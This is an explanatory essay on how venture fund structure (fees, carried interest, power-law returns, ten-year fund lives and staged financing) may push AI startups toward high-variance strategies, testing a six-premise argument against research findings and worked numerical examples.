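# How venture fund structure pushes AI startups toward high-variance strategies

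## How venture funds work and what the argument claims

Venture capital is money that specialist firms invest in young companies in exchange for shares. Most of these companies are too new to have steady revenue and too risky for bank loans. American startups raised about $320 billion this way in 2025, and 65% of it went to AI companies, according to the US venture industry's trade association (NVCA, 2026).

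The venture funds that back AI startups usually make most of their profit from a few companies, run for about ten years, and invest in each startup in instalments. The law professors Broughman and Wansley argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023) that investors in this position have reason to persuade cautious founders to take bigger risks. A stronger version of the argument adds that founders end up taking more risk than is good for them. That version depends on a series of steps, any of which could be wrong.

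### The path of a dollar

A teachers' pension fund that invests in a venture fund is a limited partner, or LP, which supplies money but has no part in daily decisions. The venture firm that manages the fund and picks its investments is the general partner, or GP. Their contract gives the fund a fixed life, typically ten years with optional extensions of a year or two, after which the GP must return money to the LPs. The LPs commit their money when they sign, and the GP calls for it later, usually within the first three to five years, when it has found a company to back.

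General partners charge a management fee, typically 2% of committed capital a year, regardless of how the investments turn out. On a $1 billion fund, that is $20 million a year. If the rate stayed the same for ten years, 20 cents of every dollar committed would go to fees instead of startups.

The fund uses the rest to buy shares in startups. Suppose it puts $10 million into a startup that both sides value at $40 million before the investment. The startup is then worth $50 million on paper, and the fund owns a fifth of it. Broughman and Wansley describe how investors stage their financing, supplying enough money for the next twelve to twenty-four months and then deciding whether to supply more. The rounds have names (seed, Series A, Series B and so on), and an investor calls any round after its first investment in a company a follow-on round. Most GPs hold back a good part of the fund for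 these.

Every funding round creates new shares, so existing holders own a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. A startup typically sells about 20% of itself at the seed round, 20% at Series A and 15% at Series B, according to Carta's *Only 1 in 5 Founding Teams Own 50 Percent After Series A*. Carta makes software that many startups use to keep records of who owns their shares. Shares set aside for employees dilute the founders further. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* puts the median founding team's stake at about 56% after a seed round, 36% after Series A and 16.1% after Series C. Founders of AI companies keep somewhat more, with 27.3% at Series B compared with 21.8% for other founders.

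Founders and employees own common stock, while the fund owns preferred stock. Preferred stock usually comes with a board seat, a veto over major decisions and a liquidation preference, which is the right to recover the investment before common shareholders receive anything. If the startup in the example sold for $8 million, the fund would take all of it. At $30 million, the fund would take its $10 million back, because converting to common stock would give it only a fifth of the price, or $6 million. The common shareholders would divide the other $20 million. Above $50 million, the fund does better by converting and taking its fifth.

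The dollar comes back at the exit, when a sale of the company or a stock-market listing lets shareholders turn their shares into cash. (Shareholders can sometimes get out earlier through a secondary sale, by selling existing shares to another investor while the company stays private.) The GP first repays the LPs' capital, then pays them a preferred return, typically 8% a year, and only then collects its carried interest, typically 20% of the profit. NVCA gives the example of a fund that turns $100 million into $300 million, with about $40 million going to the GP and $260 million to the LPs. At that rate, the pension fund gets back $2.60 for its dollar and the GP gets 40 cents. If the fund had returned 70 cents on the dollar instead, the LPs would have borne the whole 30-cent loss on their money. The GP would have earned no carried interest, but it would have owed nothing and kept its fees.

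### A $50 million offer

A high-variance strategy is a plan that raises both the chance of a very large success and the chance of failure. Broughman and Wansley list several that startups pursue. A company can grow so fast that it hires people without vetting them and ships unfinished products. It can sell below cost and let investors cover the losses, sometimes in the hope of driving out competitors. It can also sell something illegal and count on the product becoming so popular that lawmakers change the law.

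In a simplified example, an AI startup has an offer to sell today for $50 million. If the founders refuse, the company has a 5% chance of being worth $2 billion and a 95% chance of being worth nothing. Real companies have many possible outcomes in between, and a $2 billion exit several years away is worth less than $2 billion now, but the example is enough to distinguish three situations that are often lumped together as "risky".

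With a 5% chance of success, carrying on is worth $100 million on average, twice the offer, but has more variance than selling. At 2.5%, the average falls to $50 million, the same as the sale, so carrying on only adds variance. At 1%, the average is $20 million, so a company that carries on takes on more variance and gives up $30 million of expected value.

Anyone who holds many such stakes and cares only about the total should want the company to refuse the offer at 5% and accept it at 1%, and should be indifferent at 2.5%. A GP that pushes for the gamble at 5% may therefore be doing its job for the LPs, but if it pushes for the gamble at 1%, something in its own pay or position must reward variance for its own sake.

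Broughman and Wansley build their theory on the case where investors favour a good bet that the founder would rather not make. In their worked example, a cautious strategy leaves a startup worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, with equal probability. A bold one leaves it worth nothing half the time, $50 million a quarter of the time and $150 million a quarter of the time. The bold strategy has the higher average, $50 million against $33 million, so the theory doesn't depend on investors favouring bad bets.

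### Who bears the loss

The founder might hesitate because they have only one company. Suppose a GP held stakes in forty startups, each with the same $50 million offer and the same 5% chance of success, and their outcomes were independent. If all forty sold, they would bring in $2 billion in total. If all forty carried on, they would bring in $4 billion on average, from two winners, with about a 13% chance of no winner. The risk specific to each company, called idiosyncratic risk, largely averages out across the GP's forty stakes, but each founder still has a 95% chance of ending up with a worthless stake.

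That chance of ending with little or nothing is the founder's tail risk. It covers the lost shares, the years of low salary, and the forgone sale. External tail risk is the chance of severe harm to people who are not party to the investment, such as customers, bystanders, or the public.

Harm to founders and harm to outsiders don't always occur together. A startup that spends everything on an app nobody wants can ruin its founder and hurt almost no one else, while one that skips safety tests and sells at a good price before anything goes wrong can make its founder rich and leave strangers exposed to the danger. Protecting founders doesn't necessarily protect outsiders, since a founder who already has money in the bank may be more willing to risk other people's safety. In *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance*, the short version of their argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Broughman and Wansley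 conclude that investors and founders both get what they want, while other stakeholders and society may be left with risks they never agreed to. Their complaint is mainly about harm to outsiders, so the claim that founders lose needs separate support.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the case that fund structure leads founders to gamble against their own interest runs as follows.

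1. A venture fund's profit depends on a few very successful companies.
2. GPs therefore gain from variance in the companies they back.
3. The limited fund life and the need for follow-on rounds press this preference on the companies.
4. Founders cannot diversify, so variance hurts them.
5. Contracts and control make the investors' preference prevail over the founders'.
6. Founders therefore take more risk than their own welfare favours.

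The first premise is the easiest to test. It is false if a typical fund would keep most of its profit without its best one or two companies.

Even if the first claim is true, the second does not automatically follow. A few winners can produce most of a fund's profit without any GP wanting extra variance, just as a publisher can earn most of its profit from a few bestsellers and still be happy to publish safer books. Whether GPs gain from variance depends on how their pay changes when the spread of outcomes widens but the average stays the same. The premise would fail if fees made up so much of a GP's income that carried interest hardly mattered, or if one bad fund cost the GP its chance of raising the next. It would also fail if GPs mostly restrained founders. An older school of scholarship, which Broughman and Wansley call the monitor model, holds something close to this: common stock tempts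 founders to gamble, because it pays only after the investors have recovered their money, and an active board restrains them. Broughman and Wansley think the reverse, that investors push founders toward risk. Records of what boards do when founders propose or refuse a gamble would help to decide between the two views.

The third premise combines two mechanisms that may not push the same way. A startup that must raise money within eighteen months may need to show spectacular progress, not just steady progress, to get it. A big round can also return even a late-stage company to the point of maximum risk, according to *megafunds and the great re risking*, an essay from the venture firm NextView. The effect of a fund nearing the end of its life is less clear. A GP that must soon return cash might hold out for an unlikely big win, or it might tell the founders to take the $50 million. The premise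 is much weaker if companies short of cash gamble no more than companies with plenty, or if ageing funds mostly force early sales.

Whether variance hurts founders depends on what else they have. A founder with savings, a good salary and job offers has less at risk than their shareholding alone would indicate, and a secondary sale lets a founder turn some shares into cash that doesn't depend on the company. Founders may also differ from other people in how much they dislike risk. The fourth premise fails if most founders can easily shed the risk or don't dislike it in the first place.

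Control is less clear-cut than the fifth premise suggests. An investor with a minority of board seats can still refuse to join the next round, which Broughman and Wansley treat as a form of control. But in their model the founder chooses the strategy, and no contract can specify it in advance, so investors have to make the gamble attractive to the founder. They do this partly through the liquidation preference, which leaves founders little from a modest exit, and partly by offering founders a chance to sell some shares early, job security, and a new post or a face-saving sale if the company fails. The premise would be wrong if founders who disagreed with their investors about risk usually got their way. It would also be wrong if they seldom disagreed because GPs had picked founders who already wanted to gamble, though this is much harder to detect. Companies would behave the same way whether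 investors had influenced their founders or only selected them, so telling the two apart requires some way of seeing what the same founders would have done with different investors.

The sixth premise goes beyond Broughman and Wansley, and it follows from the other five only if founders are not fully compensated for the gamble they take. A founder who accepts a gamble in return for early cash and a soft landing may be better off overall, even if the gamble alone is a bad one. Whether the founder is better off also depends on when one asks. A founder might sensibly sign with a venture fund, knowing that most startups fail, and three years later face a $50 million offer that they want to accept but their investors can block. Refusing the offer would then be bad for the founder, even though the funding deal was good for them when they signed it. Evidence that founders come out ahead across the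 whole bargain, counting salary, share sales, later careers and whatever they value in running the company, would refute the claim that venture funding harms them, but it would not show that they were right to turn down the $50 million.

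## Why a few large winners and carried interest make funds favour risk

Most venture investments lose money, and a few large successes pay for the rest. The longest record comes from Horsley Bridge, an LP that has invested in hundreds of venture funds. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, reported that about 6% of those funds' investments, which received 4.5% of the money invested, produced about 60% of the returns. The sample contained just over 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014, according to a Benedict Evans essay reproduced in Climateer Invest's *Power Law* (2016). An LP that picks its funds carefully probably gets better results than the industry as a whole, so broader samples are a useful check.

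*Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports data from the venture firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. About 65% of the financings returned less than the sum invested, 10% returned at least five times the money, and 4% returned at least ten times. The count is by financing, so a company that raised four rounds could appear four times. The share of capital that lost money was lower, at about 51%, according to Correlation figures quoted in Wccftech's *VCs Lose a Lot of Money Hunting for the 10x Return*, perhaps because the largest cheques go to companies that are already established. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) found much the same pattern.

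Levine also applied the 2014 averages to an imaginary $100 million fund with twenty companies. The fund would bring in about $206 million before fees, and almost $100 million of that would come from big winners, of which it would have an average of only 0.8. Without that money, its profit would fall from $106 million to little more than $6 million. On these numbers, the argument's first premise, that a fund's profit depends on a few very successful companies, is right.

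Returns are also concentrated in other samples. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, two finance professors, cite an estimate by Sahlman that 10% of investments produce 85% of returns. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, studied 1,808 early investments made through AngelList, an online investing platform, valued as of June 2019. Of the profitable investments, 1% were worth at least 22 times the money invested, and the best was worth more than 100 times. Some of these gains existed only on paper, because AngelList generally used the price of the latest round to value companies that had not yet exited.

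A fund can have a big winner without owning the most famous startup of its year. Cambridge Associates' *Venture Capital Disrupts Itself* reports that, among the top 100 investments of each year, those outside the top ten returned an average of 8.5 times the money invested. This spreads the big winners over more funds, but each fund still needs to find one.

### What the power law implies

Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction*, took the Horsley Bridge, Correlation and AngelList results, together with the records of their own venture firm, Moonfire, and proposed a formula that roughly fits them all. If x is the multiple of its money that an investment returns, the probability density is

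f(x) = ((α − 1) / m) × (x / m)^(−α), for x ≥ m,

with an exponent α of 2.05 and a minimum return m of 0.35. It follows that the chance of returning more than x times the money is (0.35 / x)^1.05. That gives a 67% chance of a loss and a 3% chance of a return above ten times, close to Correlation's 65% and 4%. The fit is poorest at the bottom, since most failed investments return nothing at all, not 35 cents on the dollar.

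Under this formula, each doubling of the return cuts the share of companies that reach it by slightly more than half. Companies that return between 20 and 40 times the money are a little less than half as common as those that return between 10 and 20 times, but they return twice as much, so the two groups add almost equally to the average. Each further doubling adds about 97% as much as the one before. The average is therefore finite, but a large part of it comes from returns that almost nobody has ever seen.

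The average return is 7.35 times the money invested, far more than venture funds earn. Capping each investment's return at 1,000 times would lower the average to about 2.6, and a cap of 100 times would lower it to about 2.1, close to the result for Levine's imaginary fund. Farina and colleagues use such caps in their simulations and note that the best investments of the past two decades have returned between 50 and 1,000 times.

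With an exponent of 2 or less, the average return would be infinite, and Othman points out the absurd consequence that any early-stage investment would be worth making at any price. The variance, a measure of how widely returns spread around their average, is infinite unless the exponent is above 3. At 2.05, the variance measured in a sample tends to keep growing as the sample grows, because sooner or later a new company returns far more than any earlier one. Real returns have some upper limit, so their true variance is finite but very large. Othman's own estimate of the exponent, fitted only to the profitable investments, is about 2.3, which also gives a finite average and an infinite variance. Using 2.3 instead of 2.05 in the Moonfire formula would cut the average return from 7.35 to about 1.5, so a small error in the exponent can greatly change the estimated average return.

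Spreading money over ten or twenty companies does not remove this much risk. Othman drew thousands of random ten-company portfolios from the AngelList sample and compared them with an equal stake in every company in the sample. After fees, the equal stake beat 74% of the portfolios, because most of them had missed the big winners. In simulations by Farina and colleagues, the chance of losing money approached zero only when a fund held more than 200 companies. Most funds hold far fewer because partners have limited time to sit on boards. An LP can reach 200 companies by investing in ten funds, but a GP usually can't, so the GP carries a good deal of risk that its investors have diversified away.

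### Why skewed returns are not enough

Broughman and Wansley write that investors want risk because one or two outlier companies bring most of a fund's gains, and they add carried interest as another reason. A diversified investor gains nothing from variance alone, so the concentration of gains supports their conclusion only if bolder strategies also raise the average return. They may often do so, because a plan that rules out a 50-fold return gives up a good part of the expected value when so much of the average comes from rare, enormous returns. But a general partner who backs the bolder plan for this reason is seeking the higher average and only accepts the variance that comes with it.

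Dixon concludes from the Horsley Bridge data that the best funds aim for very large returns and accept more losing investments. The share of losing investments is high in bad funds, lower in good ones, and higher again in great ones. Among investments that returned more than ten times the money, the average return was almost 70 times in great funds, against about 20 times in good funds. Chen reads the data more cautiously in *Why startups are hard*, noting that funds that doubled or tripled their money and funds that returned more than five times lost money on about the same share of investments, and differed in the size of their winners.

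Even if great funds do lose more often, Dixon's comparison doesn't show that boldness raises average returns, because it sorts funds by how they turned out. If a bold group of GPs and a careful group had the same average return, the bold funds would end up at both extremes, some with a huge winner and others with none, while the careful funds would fill the middle. A chart of losing investments would then have the same U shape that Dixon found.

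Funds also gain more from avoiding failures than talk of big winners suggests. CFA Institute (2026) published an argument that cutting failures by 10% meaningfully raises a portfolio's return. By a rough calculation from Levine's figures, a fund would gain 6.5 cents per dollar invested if a tenth of its losing investments returned their cost instead of nothing. If it instead turned enough failures into big winners to have a tenth more of them, it would gain about 10 cents, assuming the 25-fold return his example implies. Finding winners is worth more, but the difference is too small for a GP to sensibly ignore failures.

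### Carried interest as an option

Carried interest can make variance attractive even when it does nothing for the average. Leaving aside fees and the preferred return, the GP receives

carry = 0.2 × max(0, proceeds − capital).

Carried interest pays off like a call option, a contract that pays its holder the gain above a set price and nothing below it. *An Option-Pricing Framework for the Valuation of Fund Management Compensation* (Buchner, Mohamed and Wagner, 2012) valued carry with the mathematics that traders use for options. An option becomes more valuable when the underlying asset's price varies more, because its holder gains from larger rises and loses nothing extra from larger falls.

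A hypothetical $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. If every company is certain to return 1.5 times the money, the fund brings in $150 million, the GP earns $10 million in carry, and the LPs receive $140 million. If each company instead has an independent 5% chance of returning 30 times the money and otherwise returns nothing, the fund has one winner on average, worth $150 million, so the average proceeds are unchanged. The possible results are as follows.

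| Winners | Probability | Proceeds | Carry | LPs receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One | 38% | $150 million | $10 million | $140 million |
| Two | 19% | $300 million | $40 million | $260 million |
| Three or more | 8% | $450 million or more | $70 million or more | $380 million or more |

Expected carry rises from $10 million to about $17.2 million, and the LPs' expected share falls by the same $7.2 million, to $132.8 million. This shift occurs because the GP takes 20% of gains without bearing the same share of losses. If it did bear that share, it would owe $20 million whenever the fund returned nothing, and a 36% chance of owing $20 million costs $7.2 million on average.

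A GP that cared only about its average carry would accept much worse gambles than this, even some that lose money on average. If each company's chance of success were 3.3% instead of 5%, average proceeds would be about $99 million, slightly less than the fund had invested. Expected carry would still be about $10 million, the same as in the fund that was certain to make a 50% profit, but the LPs would receive about $89 million on average instead of $140 million.

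Whether carried interest makes a GP favour risk in a particular case depends on how the rest of the fund is doing. Section 1's example had a startup with a $50 million offer and, in its worst version, only a 1% chance of reaching $2 billion if the founders refused. A fund with a fifth of the shares would get $10 million from the sale, or a 1% chance of $400 million. If the same $100 million fund's other companies had already brought in $150 million, selling would add $2 million to the GP's carry, while refusing would add $800,000 on average, so the GP would do better to sell. If the other companies had brought in only $60 million, the sale would bring the fund to $70 million and the GP would get no carry. Refusing would give the GP a 1% chance of $72 million in carry, worth $720,000 on average. The GP would then gain from refusing, even though the LPs would on average lose most of the $10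 million they would have received from the sale.

Carry therefore rewards variance most when a fund could finish above or below the point where carry begins. A GP whose fund is safely in profit gains or loses 20 cents for each dollar the fund gains or loses, and so has no reason to prefer the riskier of two investments with the same expected return.

A preferred return raises the point at which the GP starts to earn carry. At 8% a year, a $100 million fund that returned all its money after seven years would owe its LPs about $171 million before the GP earned any carry. The fund with a sure $150 million would then pay no carry. The risky fund would still pay an average of about $13.4 million, all from the cases with two or more winners, if the contract lets the GP catch up to a full 20% of the profit. A preferred return is meant to protect LPs, but it can give the GP a stronger reason to take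 risks.

Some contracts favour the GP further by paying carry deal by deal, on each successful company, without waiting for the whole fund to reach a benchmark. If the GP never had to set losses against gains, each winner in the example would bring it 20% of $145 million, or $29 million. With one winner on average, the risky fund would pay almost three times as much carry as the safe one. *Paying for Performance in Private Equity*, an analysis of venture partnership agreements, associates deal-by-deal carry with higher returns both before and after fees. Better GPs may negotiate better terms, although the result held up when the analysis allowed for the tendency of good GPs to keep doing well. Either way, the finding is hard to square with the idea that option-like pay usually costs LPs money by drawing GPs into poor bets.

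### Whether GPs want the risk

The calculations so far assume a GP that cares only about its average pay. Real partners have mortgages to pay and careers to protect, so the risky fund's 36% chance of paying them no carry also matters to them.

Under the same contract, a rich partner may take a risk that a poorer one would avoid. Suppose one person owned the GP and each doubling of their wealth gave them the same extra satisfaction, a common baseline assumption in economics. With $10 million of other wealth, they would value the risky fund's carry as highly as a sure $10.7 million, so they would choose it over the safe fund's $10 million. With only $5 million of other wealth, they would value it at about $9.1 million and choose the safe fund.

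Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) work out this balance in general in *The Price of Diversifiable Risk in Venture Capital and Private Equity*. A risk-averse GP that shared equally in gains and losses would try to reduce the fund's risk. If its share began only at or above the return it expected to earn, it would try to increase the risk. At some starting point between these two cases, the GP's dislike of risk and the value of the option cancel out. They argue that ordinary venture contracts, in which carry begins as soon as the fund makes any profit, roughly achieve this balance. However, they prove only that a balancing point exists, not that it is at zero profit, and an 8% preferred return would push the GP back toward risk.

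Ewens and colleagues also tested how risk relates to return in 1,040 venture funds that started between 1980 and 2007. They estimated how much each fund's quarterly returns moved with the stock market, allowing for a lag of up to a year because funds revise their valuations slowly. They treated the remaining swings as the fund's idiosyncratic risk and sorted the funds by it into four equal groups. The group with the most idiosyncratic risk had an alpha, or return above what market risk would predict, of 2.55% per quarter after fees, compared with −1.6% for the group with the least.

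This looks at first like a reward for gambling, but their explanation is that GPs dislike idiosyncratic risk and make founders pay for it. In the model, a GP accepts a company only if

φθIμ − ½A(φθI)²σ² ≥ e.

Here I is the money invested, θ is the share of the company that the fund receives, and φ is the GP's cut of the fund's stake. The company's average payoff per dollar invested is μ, its variance is σ², A measures how much the GP dislikes risk, and e is the value of the GP's time. A higher variance increases the second term, so the founder must offer a larger share to make the deal acceptable.

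In an illustrative case, the fund invests $10 million at an average payoff of 3, the GP's cut is 20%, risk aversion is 0.5 per million dollars, and the GP's time is worth $1 million. At a variance of 4, the founder must give up about 19% of the company, which values it at about $52 million after the investment. Raising the variance to 8 increases the stake the founder must give up to 25% and lowers the valuation to $40 million. At a variance slightly above 8, the GP refuses at any price, even if the company would be a good investment for someone with a diversified portfolio.

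The LPs benefit from the lower price of risky companies because they agreed the GP's cut before anyone knew which companies the fund would buy. Their money buys a larger share of a risky company, even though they can diversify and didn't need compensation for the risk. If GPs liked variance for its own sake, they would bid up the prices of risky companies, and the riskiest funds would tend to earn less than the others. In the data, the riskiest funds tend to earn more, which is evidence against the second premise, that GPs gain from variance in the companies they back.

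This evidence is not conclusive. Ewens and colleagues measured risk and return over the same years, and when returns are heavily skewed, a sample that happens to contain a big winner has both a higher average and a higher variance. Some of the gap could arise this way even if nobody charged for risk. The pattern held after checks for fund size, starting year, investment stage and stale valuations, but those checks don't rule this out. The two halves of the paper are also hard to reconcile, because a GP whose contract leaves it indifferent to a little extra risk has no reason to charge founders for it. And the price is set only at the time of investment. A GP could demand a discount for a risky company and then, if the fund is below the point where carry begins, press the founders to take still more risk after it has bought the shares.

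GPs also seem to avoid risk when enough of their own money is involved. Bienz, Thorburn and Walz (2020), in *Ownership, wealth, and risk-taking*, studied private equity funds in Norway and found that managers chose less risky companies when their stake in the fund was larger relative to their wealth. But three-quarters of venture funds have a GP stake of only 3.7% or less, according to Shad and Dowd (2025), in *Fund Economics Report 2025*. A GP with a 3.7% stake would lose $3.7 million if the example fund returned nothing, much less than the $20 million it would owe if it shared losses as it shares gains. That loss may still be painful for the partners, since Ewens and colleagues note that funds often require wealthy GPs to commit between 30% and 70% of what they own.

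A GP that dislikes risk may still back very risky companies. Johnston (2022), in *Sustainable Venture Capital*, summarises research by Buchner and co-authors on 308 venture funds and 10,131 companies, which found higher returns in funds that spread their money across more industries and stages. Less experienced firms did not show this pattern. Buchner and co-authors attribute it to diversification, which makes risk-averse managers comfortable with riskier companies. For a founder, the effect is much the same as if the investor liked risk.

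### Fees and the next fund

Carry is also only part of a GP's income. Metrick and Yasuda (2010), in *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, examined 238 funds raised between 1993 and 2006, including both venture funds and buyout funds, which buy established companies. They estimated that about two-thirds of the managers' expected revenue did not depend on performance. The example fund has the same proportions if its companies are safe: a 2% fee for ten years brings in $20 million, against $10 million in carry. Moving to the risky companies would raise the GP's expected income from $30 million to about $37.2 million, an increase of 24%, whereas carry alone would rise by 72%. (The example ignores the fact that fees reduce the money available to invest.)

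Fees weaken the incentive to take risks but don't reverse it, because the GP collects them whichever strategy the companies follow. They may even make it easier for the GP to gamble, as other wealth did for the imaginary owner above. Robinson and Sensoy found that GPs' pay rises in fundraising booms and shifts toward fixed pay, so GPs who raise money in a boom have less of their income at stake if their companies fail.

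The prospect of more fees gives a GP a reason to protect its next fund. Suppose the GP would lose its next fund if it returned nothing, and would secure it with any other result. The risky strategy adds $7.2 million in expected carry but creates a 36% chance of losing the next fund, so it leaves the GP better off on average only if that fund is worth less than $20 million to the GP. A successor of the same size would collect $20 million in fees over ten years and might earn carry as well, but salaries and other costs would use up much of the money, so either strategy could be the better choice. In practice, the safe strategy could also endanger the next fund, because a 50% profit over seven years is less than 6% a year, and LPs might not invest again for that return.

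Chung, Sensoy and colleagues (2011), in *Pay for Performance from Future Fund Flows*, used data from 1969 to 2009 to estimate how much good performance earns a GP through later funds. For a first-time venture fund, each extra dollar of carry came with another 39 to 44 cents in expected income from future funds, compared with $1.29 to $2.35 for a first-time buyout fund. The researchers expected the effect to be weaker in venture capital, partly because venture returns vary so much that one fund's return is weak evidence of a GP's ability. Assuming the GP could raise up to five more funds, the figure was 35 cents for its second venture fund and 18 cents for its third, by which point LPs have largely formed their view of the GP. These figures measure the reward for a higher return, not the penalty for a riskier one, but they suggest that the prospect of raising another fund influences established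 venture firms least.

The most direct study of the question, *Rewarding risk-taking or skill?* (Buchner and Wagner, 2017), models the pay of private equity managers and finds that it encourages excessive risk when managers consider only their current fund. When managers also count income from later funds, the skilled ones have reason to reduce risk because they have more future income to lose. However, the paper lists buyout funds among its subjects, and the next fund is worth several times as much to a GP, relative to carry, in buyouts as in venture capital. The same restraint probably exists among venture investors in a weaker form, and it is likely to be weakest where a GP has little prospect of raising another fund and its current one has not yet earned any carry.

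## How a ten-year fund life affects timing and risk

A GP that raised a fund in 2016 promised to return its LPs' money by about 2026. The fund could wait ten years for a startup it backed in 2016 but only six for one it backed in 2020, even if the second startup's product needed just as long to develop.

### From the first investment to the last extension

The ten-year term comes from partnerships that explored for oil and developed property. The first venture partnership, formed in 1958, copied their fixed lives, according to work by Gompers and Lerner cited in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014). LPs still want a limit because a GP could otherwise hold their money and charge fees on it indefinitely.

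Venture firms usually set aside a fund's first five years for investing and the next five for selling, according to *Dream Maker vs. Dream Taker* (Yao, 2019), a dissertation on startup boards. But they choose most of their companies in the first three years. Barrot studied 3,435 North American funds raised between 1980 and 2010 and found that 48% of their first investments in a company came within two years of the fund's start and 66% within three. At that pace, the 2016 fund would have chosen two-thirds of its companies by the end of 2018.

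Later in a fund's life, more of the money goes to follow-on rounds, which the GP pays for from the fund's reserves. *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds* (Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing investors supplied 65% of follow-on investments in Israel. Only 1.5% of the startups in its main sample later received money from a second fund of the same venture firm, so a startup can't count on help from the firm's next fund once the first has run out of money.

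GPs raise a new fund every three to five years, so the GP that raised a fund in 2016 would have gone back to LPs between 2019 and 2021. Half of the exits in Barrot's sample came after the fund's sixth year, so LPs often have to judge a GP mainly on paper valuations.

A fund can keep selling companies after its tenth year, but most of the 24 fund prospectuses that Barrot read required a majority of LPs to approve an extension. If the fund still holds companies when its term and any extension end, LPs seldom take the shares themselves. Instead, they let the GP continue selling for a reduced fee or none.

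### Why a deadline can cut risk or add to it

A deadline matters because a GP cannot always sell its shares for what they are worth. Outside buyers know less about a startup than its investors do, so they offer less, especially when the company is young.

Suppose the startup with the $50 million offer has a 5% chance of being worth $2 billion, but needs five more years to find out. A fund with a fifth of the shares would get $10 million from the sale, or $20 million on average from waiting. A GP with six years left could wait, but one with only a year left would have to sell its shares to another investor before the outcome was known. If buyers demanded a discount of more than half off the $20 million, that GP would do better to accept the $50 million offer. The deadline would then reduce variance, which would please a founder who wanted to sell but not one who wanted to keep building.

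Discounts this large do occur. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 sold at a 59.1% discount (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). Some of that discount probably reflects the companies' loss of value since the 2021 boom rather than sellers' urgency.

The GP with one year left might also look for a faster gamble. Suppose the startup could rush out an unfinished product, which would give it a 2% chance of being worth $1.5 billion within the year and a 98% chance of being worth nothing. The launch would make the startup worth $30 million on average, less than the offer. But if the fund had raised $100 million and its other companies had returned only $60 million, a sale would earn the GP no carry, while the launch would earn it about $1 million on average. If the other companies had returned $150 million, the sale would add $2 million to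 the GP's carry, while the launch would add only $1.2 million on average. The deadline rules out the patient plan in both cases, and whether the GP earns more from the sale or the launch depends on how much the other companies have returned.

Older research supports both possibilities. Barrot cites a study by Masulis and Nahata in which funds sold companies more cheaply as they approached liquidation. He also cites one by Ljungqvist, Richardson and Wolfenzon in which younger buyout funds made riskier purchases late in life, especially after poor early results. The second study covers established companies, so it shows that a deadline can encourage gambling but not how often this happens with startups.

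### What ageing funds buy

Barrot found that GPs also respond to the deadline by choosing companies that will be ready to sell in time. On average, funds more than three years old picked companies that were 3.5 years older than those younger funds picked and had already raised half a funding round more. The pattern also held within individual funds. The companies a fund picked in its fourth year were 8% to 16% older, on average, than those it picked in its first.

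To check whether the deadline was responsible, Barrot ran the same test on corporate venture funds, which belong to large companies, and evergreen funds, which reinvest their proceeds instead of paying them out. Neither type usually has a fixed end date, and their choices did not change as they aged. These funds differ from ordinary ones in other ways. For example, a corporate fund may put its parent's strategy ahead of selling its stakes. But this result is still good evidence that the deadline matters.

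The published version of the study, Barrot (2017), reports that companies backed by funds with more time left increased their patents significantly more. In the 2014 version, a difference of about three years in fund age was associated with a 17% to 25% difference in patent growth. Barrot accepts either of two explanations, that the funds' patience may have helped these companies innovate or that younger funds may have found them at a stage when patents grow quickly.

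The 2017 paper also found that GPs turned to less innovative companies when their fund had done well early, as the option-like shape of carried interest predicts. The 2014 version found a different pattern among first-time funds, perhaps because their managers think more about raising a second fund than about carry on the first.

A shorter remaining fund life generally leads GPs to make new investments in safer companies, which is the opposite of what the argument's third premise requires. However, a weak early record pushes GPs toward riskier companies.

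### What late money costs a startup

A founder who does raise a first round from an ageing fund may be at a disadvantage. Haran Rosen and colleagues studied 1,043 Israeli startups that each raised a seed round from a single venture fund. The sample covered 202 funds, and 23.5% of the startups had reached an exit, nearly always by being bought. The researchers estimated

Exit = β₁ × FundAge + β₂ × ln(DealAmount) + β₃ × PortfolioSize + fixed effects,

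where Exit is 1 if the startup was sold or listed and 0 otherwise. The fixed effects remove whatever is typical of a fund, a year, an industry or the investor's country, so that a skilled GP's results don't distort the comparison. The estimate of β₁ was −0.0506. Each extra year of fund age at the time of investment lowered the chance of an exit by about five percentage points, or roughly a fifth of the average.

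The direction of this result is more certain than its size. A fund gets one year older with each calendar year, so once the researchers removed the averages for each fund and each year, the only remaining differences in age came from the time of year at which deals closed. When they did not remove the fund averages, they could compare funds of different ages in the same year, and the effect was smaller but still statistically significant. They also found a negative effect in 10,849 American seed investments.

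This study counts a sale at any price as an exit, so a higher exit rate might only mean more low-priced sales. Another version of the paper, also called *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds* (Montag, Haran Rosen and colleagues), found that early investments also did better against stock-market benchmarks, which makes this explanation less likely.

Haran Rosen and colleagues give three explanations, the first of which is money. Each extra year of fund age reduced the number of follow-on investments from the same fund by 0.28, or 27% of the average of 1.04. The startups' quality can't fully explain this, because when two funds of different ages backed the same company, the younger one was more likely to invest again. Fund age also reduced the chance of an exit by more in industries that need a lot of capital.

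Founders may also get less attention from older funds. A partner from the venture firm sat on the board of 73% of the startups, and each extra year of fund age lowered the chance of having a partner on the board by about seven percentage points. Age did more harm when the fund specialised in one or two industries, which suggests that founders were losing useful advice.

The remaining explanation is that the best founders choose young funds, leaving weaker startups to older ones. About 32% of startups had a founder with recent experience of another startup, and that share fell by about eight percentage points with each year of fund age. However, experienced founders were not significantly more likely to reach an exit after adjusting for investment size, so experience may be a poor measure of startup quality.

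The study also surveyed 101 founders and investors. For a quantum computing startup that would need a lot of capital, 69 preferred a one-year-old fund to a four-year-old one as the backer. For an online marketing startup that would soon support itself, 68 had no preference. When the older fund had $30 million left and the younger only $8 million, 69 chose the older fund for the quantum startup, so respondents valued a young fund mainly for its unspent money.

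These results seem to conflict with Barrot's, in which experienced GPs had more successful exits from their later investments. The results probably differ because Barrot's GPs could choose more mature companies as their funds aged, while the Israeli study compared only seed rounds.

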